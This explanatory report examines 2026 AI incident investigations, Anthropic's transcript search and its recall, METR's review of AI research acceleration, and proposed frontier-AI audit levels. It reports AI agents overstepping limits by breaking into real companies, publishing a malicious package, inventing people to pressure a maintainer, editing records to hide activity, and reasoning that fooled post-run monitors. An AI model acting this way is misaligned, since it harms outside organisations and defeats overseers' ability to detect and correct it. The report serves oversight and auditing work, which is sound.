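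Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Perrigo (2026) presents this as a paradox in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, because the more capable AI systems become, the more their investigators may have to rely on AI. Some of the difficulty was avoidable. An open model like the one Hugging Face used for its own logs, running on machines that OpenAI controlled, would not have been a participant in the incident, though it might have been worse at the job.

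These problems affect some findings much more than others. A person could read any damning passage the AI pointed to, but when it reported finding nothing, the investigators had only that report to rely on. One of its early searches for deception missed the falsified entries, and even a later search designed to find them missed a case the investigators already knew about. That is a good reason to be cautious about the report's more comforting statements, such as that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they rely on searches by the same model.

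### Whether the investigation was independent

Much of the criticism concerned the dates the investigation covered. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the details of the incident "scary" but the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The agreed period left out both the message boards of May and the takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. An AI system gaining control of its developer's computers is closer to what people mean by loss of control than a break-in at another company is, so the outside investigators examined the arguably less important part of the incident.

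In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the company might have "limited an independent audit". Citing *The New York Times*, the office complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. That is nearly accurate. The official period was two and a half weeks, but apart from one transcript from 26 June, nearly everything the investigators analysed came from 7–13 July. The office also cited the nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had since found as evidence that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

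OpenAI stopped at 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That date is a sensible boundary for an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but a poor one for an inquiry into what OpenAI's agents were doing that summer. A company choosing between the two inquiries has an obvious interest in the first.

Other readers objected to the word "independent", pointing out that OpenAI supplied the data and computing power, could cut the text, and could decline to invite METR next time. One wanted a body for AI companies like the American agency that investigates air crashes, with access guaranteed by law. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that the planning had begun before the period they could examine.

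The investigators answer part of this in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might deter companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors would put that in writing, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. Because this kind of pressure would soften a report, the unflattering findings probably aren't exaggerated, and some of the mild wording may originally have been stronger.

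Cotra, one of the three, was less restrained in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot and wrote that it might be the last one we get. That is a forecast, not a finding, so it belonged in a blog post regardless of what OpenAI thought of it.

METR and Redwood argue, against the critics, that the exercise set an excellent precedent. Although no law required it, OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and expanded their access twice when they found it insufficient. If they had withdrawn in protest, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains, contains almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words.

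The case for this investigation as a precedent depends on whether later ones get better terms or companies learn that they can call an investigation "independent" after allowing only six days and a narrow set of questions. Both sides could accept that OpenAI controlled which events the investigators examined and which facts they could publish, while the investigators controlled their conclusions. Their report is credible about the second week of July, with some allowance for an AI having read most of the material, but it doesn't support OpenAI on anything outside that week.

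## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for further incidents

METR and Redwood looked closely at a short stretch of OpenAI's records, while Anthropic searched a far larger number of its own for similar behaviour by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. The value of that claim depends on whether the search would have found other incidents if they existed.

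### The four incidents

All four happened in hacking exercises built by the security firm Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task.
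- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
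- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target online, broke into an unrelated company, and stopped once it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that there were no other victims.

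### How Anthropic searched

Anthropic began the first of two searches on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents by the next day.

The July search missed the January incident. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, so an outsider's request for data led to the discovery of the fourth incident. The search seems to have failed because the agents never reached the January transcripts, not because they misread them.

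Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those in a second scan and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

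### Recall, and what four out of four can show

Recall is the share of real cases that a search catches:

recall = real cases found / all real cases

A claim that there were no incidents depends on the search's recall, the share of real incidents it detects, because a search with low recall will often find nothing even when incidents exist. Searching more transcripts does not raise recall, so a search that detects one incident in ten has a recall of 10% whether it covers 500 transcripts or 481 million.

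Nobody knows how many real cases there are, so the only direct evidence about recall is how the search did on the four known ones. It found all of them, which sounds like 100%. But if the search catches each incident independently with the same probability, then:

P(it finds all four) = recall^4

A search with about 47% recall has a 5% chance of finding all four incidents (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). Finding four out of four is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses just over half of all incidents.

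Four of the seven runs were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so a search that caught one would probably catch the other three. Counting runs instead of incidents would raise the lower limit to 65%, based on seven out of seven, but that figure treats the runs as independent.

Even 47% may be too high. Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search, and people usually check that a new search finds the cases they already have. If Anthropic would have adjusted the search until it found all four, then finding them was certain whatever the recall for unknown cases, and the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The four incidents also share a supplier, a type of exercise and a configuration error, so the search could be very good at finding similar incidents and still miss most other kinds.

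The table shows the probability that the search would find nothing new if there were further incidents, assuming it catches or misses each one independently.

| Further incidents that really happened | Finds none if recall is 47% | Finds none if recall is 75% | Finds none if recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

So even a mediocre search is good evidence against five more incidents of the kind it can recognise, but much weaker evidence against one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of exactly one more incident and a 50% chance of none should lower the first figure to 35% if the search's recall is 47%, or to 5% if it is 95%. If several incidents share a feature that the search cannot detect, it will miss all of them, and the reassuring figures in the bottom row no longer apply.

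### Where the search could have missed something

The search found an incident only if both scans flagged it. If each scan caught 90% of the incidents it examined, the search would find 81% of the incidents in the transcripts Anthropic included, and it would miss any in the transcripts left out.

The first scan excluded about 472 million transcripts because they lacked sufficient signs of internet access. This is a sensible way to look for attacks on outside organisations, but a poor way to look for an agent attacking Anthropic's own systems, since such an attack might involve only internal addresses. OpenAI's agents took over some of OpenAI's own systems in July, so this kind of incident is a realistic possibility.

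The second scan relied on Claude to judge what other Claude models had done, and Anthropic's own experiments give reason to worry about that judgement. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In the original run, its reasoning clearly treated what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier statements that the internet was simulated interfered with its judgement.

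The model's reasoning can also mislead a reader of the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that check agents' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. These monitors were separate from the search, which did find that incident again. But Anthropic was looking for a case it already knew about, and the search might have missed an unknown one with equally persuasive reasoning.

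In July, Anthropic's staff concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. It now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

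The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. A model that tried to break into a company and failed might not meet that threshold, though the attempt would be just as informative about the model.

### Checks that would make the claim stronger

Anthropic's short description of the search gives no figure for recall. Four additions would make the negative claim easier to believe:

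1. Planted test cases. Someone outside the search team could hide realistic transcripts of misconduct among the real ones and count how many the search finds. If it found 29 out of 29, recall for cases of that kind would be at least 90%, at 95% confidence, and 59 out of 59 would show at least 95%. Anthropic already has suitable material, because it has built simulated versions of its own and other companies' incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The planted cases should include some that look nothing like the original four.
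2. A random sample read by outsiders. This would show whether Claude had been too lenient in borderline cases, but it could not rule out a few rare ones. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the July search belonged to the incidents it found, so someone who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 64% chance of seeing none of the six. Outsiders would do better to sample mainly from hacking tests and from the transcripts that Claude cleared in the second scan.
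3. A different model as reader. Another company's model would be less likely to share Claude's blind spots, though it would have its own, as METR's investigators found when GPT-5.6 Sol played down malicious code. It would also help to hide the agent's reasoning from the reader in one pass and show only its actions and their results, since the reasoning is what misled the monitors.
4. A statement of what Anthropic did not keep or did not search. "Many" non-hacking tests means that the search left some out, and the list does not mention customers' use of Claude, which Anthropic may have good privacy reasons not to search. The July search went wrong on exactly this point, so it is probably the cheapest improvement of the four.

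METR could do some of this work. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Incidents in other organisations' records

The search did not cover tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, across seven models, in which the Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

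In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the Institute has found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

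Anthropic's September assessment reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents. That may be true of those four, but it would be a bad guide to what Mythos 5 does elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that its assessment excluded the runs in the Institute's report, which had been published five weeks earlier.

These runs took place in the Institute's own research environment, so Anthropic could not have found them by searching its own transcripts unless it had kept copies of the exchanges between the Institute and the model. Every company's search has the same limit, because outside testers and customers also run the company's models and may hold the only full record of what happened. Anthropic later examined the nine Mythos 5 runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

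The Institute discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. Without Tor, it might have continued for longer. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. With so few transcripts, people could check much more of the machine's work than is possible with 481 million, so the Institute's count of 10 is probably close to complete for this exercise. The Institute is still auditing its older tests.

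Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a hacking test and attacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported.

Google disclosed its own incidents on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time.

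Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the cases at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that came from Irregular's tests were substantially one problem at one supplier. An outsider should therefore not count them as four independent failures of containment. But the supplier's error explains only how the models reached the internet, not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real while Gemini stopped.

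Google and Meta could probably have found their own cases. Anthropic found its incidents in transcripts of its models' runs in Irregular's exercises, and the other companies may well have had similar transcripts. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the configuration error until Anthropic's July search. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the affected companies in late July. So Anthropic's search, despite its gaps, probably led to the discovery of the incidents at Google and Meta.

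Searching transcripts afterwards is also a substitute for monitoring the tests as they run. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

Google said it had not disclosed the break-ins because it considered them "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Its seven weeks of silence were therefore not due to a failed search. In July Anthropic also thought its incidents were mainly operational failures, but it published them. Under Google's rule, Anthropic could have found the same three incidents in the same 141,006 runs without disclosing them.

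## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's check of it

Anthropic's risk reports present arguments about harm its models could still do, whereas its transcript search dealt with harm they had already done. The company published its second full report on 14 August 2026, and METR spent much of the autumn checking the part on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

### How a risk report argues

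Anthropic's risk reports began with a 2025 pilot on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that Anthropic chose the more modest name "risk report" because "safety case" implies, in other industries, rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has neither.

Anthropic first hoped to give three separate arguments: that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that it would not want to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Models can already do a lot of damage if nobody is watching, an unusual situation can occasionally make a well-behaved model misbehave, and no leading company had all the monitoring it would need. So the team listed nine ways a catastrophe might begin, such as a model stealing its own weights (the numbers that make it up), and defended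 a few dozen smaller claims about why each was unlikely. The work took six months, much of it spent asking people across the company who would notice if a model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. According to Bowman, METR disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

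Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment defends eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes a review of the argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent. The numbered claims help critics, who can dispute one and see which conclusions depend on it.

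But a careful argument can still rest on a false belief about the company's own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts after discovering that the filters had been off for these chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary for security specialists, reports that this went unnoticed by Anthropic for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers of the February report had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and they could not have learned this from the report's argument.

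### Why the speed of AI research matters

If AI helps build better AI, the better AI can help more, and progress may keep getting faster. People would then have less time to find and fix problems between generations of models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks, therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

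A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of what researchers get done. Cotra shows this with a simple model. A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of each unit of it. The two growth rates add up:

overall progress = growth in computing power + growth in software efficiency

Suppose computing power and software each contributed one unit of progress at first. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, doubling overall progress from 2 to 4 requires software progress to triple from 1 to 3. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on the computing power available for experiments. If both matter equally, and the supply of experimental computing power stays on its old path, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much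 labour.

| Increase in researchers' effective labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster rate takes even more labour. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be multiplying Anthropic researchers' labour by about 10. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold boost. METR's own research has found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, which weakens the support these reports give her estimate.

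The table also helps distinguish researchers' output from overall progress, which are often confused. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubled output would give only about 1.2 times the overall progress in the simple model, well short of Anthropic's threshold.

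### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly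 two than as less than two.

METR is right about this. At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 719 days, compared with 730 days at exactly twice the rate. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to notice an 11-day difference, so "not yet" gave a false impression of a clear gap.

In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best guess, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower. The wording would hardly have mattered if the threshold had been 3. But the threshold was 2, and the sentence gave readers no hint that Anthropic thought it might already be above the threshold, which was the most important thing they could have learned.

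### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. As usual, METR was not paid but could use the company's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa notes that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

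It published the results on 5 November. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
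| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The spread is wide partly because the result is a ratio, which depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13.5 points a year, the same recent progress gives a ratio of only 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

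According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A reader who gives some weight to each method should probably estimate a little below 1.9, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate had otherwise not changed. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI, with each generation better at the job.) He thinks the newer, unreleased models rule out that explanation. They also raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR could place these models on the timeline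 because Anthropic told it when each became available to most employees, a date outsiders normally never see.

The best models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, and all of the benchmarks test well-specified tasks with clear answers. A model could improve twice as fast on those tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment is pointless.

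The cause of the acceleration is harder to find than its rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that scores had already been rising faster than the trend since 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models came from a new way of training that did not require AI to do the research.

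METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration it measured comes mostly from people working with AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

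The result surprised people close to METR, which makes it more convincing than if researchers had set out to confirm their fears. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He thinks insiders had been warning loudly for months that their private information was alarming, and that outsiders should have believed them.

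### Low risk, with a warning threshold possibly crossed

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Somebody defending Anthropic can say only that an outside evaluator confirmed its safety claim, and a critic can say only that the evaluator found the company had passed its own threshold. Both can be true, because the threshold is about the speed of research, and a company can pass it while its current models are still unable to do the research alone. The threshold is meant as an early warning, which is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

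Whether Anthropic had in fact crossed the threshold is close to a coin toss on METR's published numbers. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which makes a true figure of 2 or more about as likely as not. The result also depends on how one reads the policy. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution was:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

That falls short of 2 if only AI's share counts. If overall progress must double and AI need only be the plausible main cause, 1.9 nearly meets the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy's baseline is a time before AI contributed much, but METR's earlier period runs to October 2025, when AI was already writing a good deal of code. If AI had already sped up progress during that period,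 METR's ratio understates the increase since the policy's baseline.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with the US government before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publication, it stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

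The policy allows this because a speed-up counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. With this wording, Anthropic can also accept that it has reached the threshold without accepting METR's suggestion that it may have done so by July. METR's report or the company's lawyers may have prompted the change, and the dates fit both explanations. The lawyers would want every known risk in the filing before what could be the largest share sale in history.

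The reassuring half of METR's verdict was also getting old when it appeared, because it covers models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, they improved as much in those 113 days as they once would have in more than seven months. Anthropic's report was already a month behind when it came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

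### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers.

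Bot Mutiny says METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reason is believable, because a competitor would learn a lot from knowing which methods were working and where Anthropic was stuck. For anyone worried that AI research is going too fast, there is also a safety argument for not helping other developers catch up. But Anthropic could have given the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and a reader cannot tell which it did.

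METR can, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It used that right to tell readers that most of the best evidence was missing, and it added a table describing the gaps. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had used a similar right to reassure readers. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions, so its willingness to criticise them counts in its favour.

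A reader can therefore be fairly sure that people who saw the private data concluded that progress had roughly doubled, that Anthropic did not stop them from saying so, and that the missing evidence did not change their conclusion. The published benchmark analysis supports the same conclusion, though weakly at the lower end of its range.

Outsiders cannot check what caused the acceleration. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted its reasons for the 80% figure, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis behind the claim that no bottleneck is in sight is also redacted. Anthropic's most important safety statement that month was that it had crossed its threshold, which it now says is because of what it expects from future models. Outsiders cannot check those expectations either, because forecasts are among the things Anthropic removed from METR's report.

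More evidence might not have settled the argument. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. Because the hidden evidence needed interpreting, readers have to trust METR's skill as well as its honesty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that with evidence this ambiguous a good evaluator would conclude "about twice as fast" 70% of the time if that was true, and 25% of the time if the real figure was nearer 1.3 times. That conclusion would have a likelihood ratio of 2.8 and would raise a 50% belief in it to 74%. If a second team independently reached the same conclusion from the same private data, the belief would rise to about 89%. The real gain would be smaller because two teams reading the same data might make the same mistake.

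Anthropic's interests are harder to infer here than in most safety disputes. A finding of rapid progress brings the company closer to its own safety threshold but would also appeal to investors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR's visit overlapped with preparations for the share sale and with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. A cynic could attribute almost any redaction to one motive or the other, which is a good reason not to guess at motives.

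Anthropic limited the check through redaction and also by dropping, midway through, a plan for METR to verify how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic was not hiding a result. But a record of that division would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, and outsiders still don't have one for either company. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or before it, and had received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

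More access seems to have brought more redaction. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, and cut nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, and called their work relatively lightweight. The lack of cuts is a good sign only if they had seen material that Anthropic had reason to redact.

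### The February report, which METR found inadequate

METR had been more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR's main criticism was of a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. In a hypothetical survey where 16 people answered and none said yes, the true share of "yes" answers could still plausibly be as high as about 17%.

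METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of reports is weaker because a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

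METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in both May and November, but for quite different reasons. In May it explained what was wrong with the argument, so readers could judge whether a small survey with badly framed questions was a serious flaw. METR had far better evidence in November but could show readers much less of it.

In May, METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before it automated the whole job. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports, and the version in force since July covers this kind of speedup. By November, Anthropic said its own research was speeding up in this way.

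## What full third-party verification would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In each audit, a third party would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are small-scale versions of such audits.

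The definition has two parts because a company can meet one and fail the other. For example, a company could truthfully say that its staff read safety alerts once a month, but that would still be a terrible practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its best-known model. Events in 2026 showed how an audit could accurately assess what it examined and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so an audit of ChatGPT would have missed it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons worked on its public products but were off for contractors' chats. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before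 release, which is too late to catch problems that start during training.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors accept without checking. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model, with its safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; the company's written statements | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
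| 2. Moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Secret training runs, and problems in anything they did not sample |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, the training data, internal messages about safety, and all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
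| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. It recommends that level as a minimum for all frontier companies, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for cases where it is too risky for the parties to trust anyone, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

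METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn resembled level 2 in length and in the kinds of records METR saw. But METR investigated only one question, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose that after an incident with rogue agents, a company announces that "every agent's credentials were revoked within 24 hours". (Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens used to get into a computer system.) The company and the numbers below are invented.

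Nobody can test the claim as worded, because it doesn't say which agents it covers or when the 24 hours began. The auditor and the company might agree on this version:

> By 12:00 UTC on 4 March, 24 hours after the first alert, none of the company's systems accepted any credential that an agent in the affected test had received, found, stolen or created.

The last four verbs are needed because OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts and stole a key that let them forge passes. A company that cancelled only the credentials it had issued would have left those working. The new wording also leaves out other organisations' systems, because a company can't cancel their passwords. It would need to make a separate claim about when it warned those organisations.

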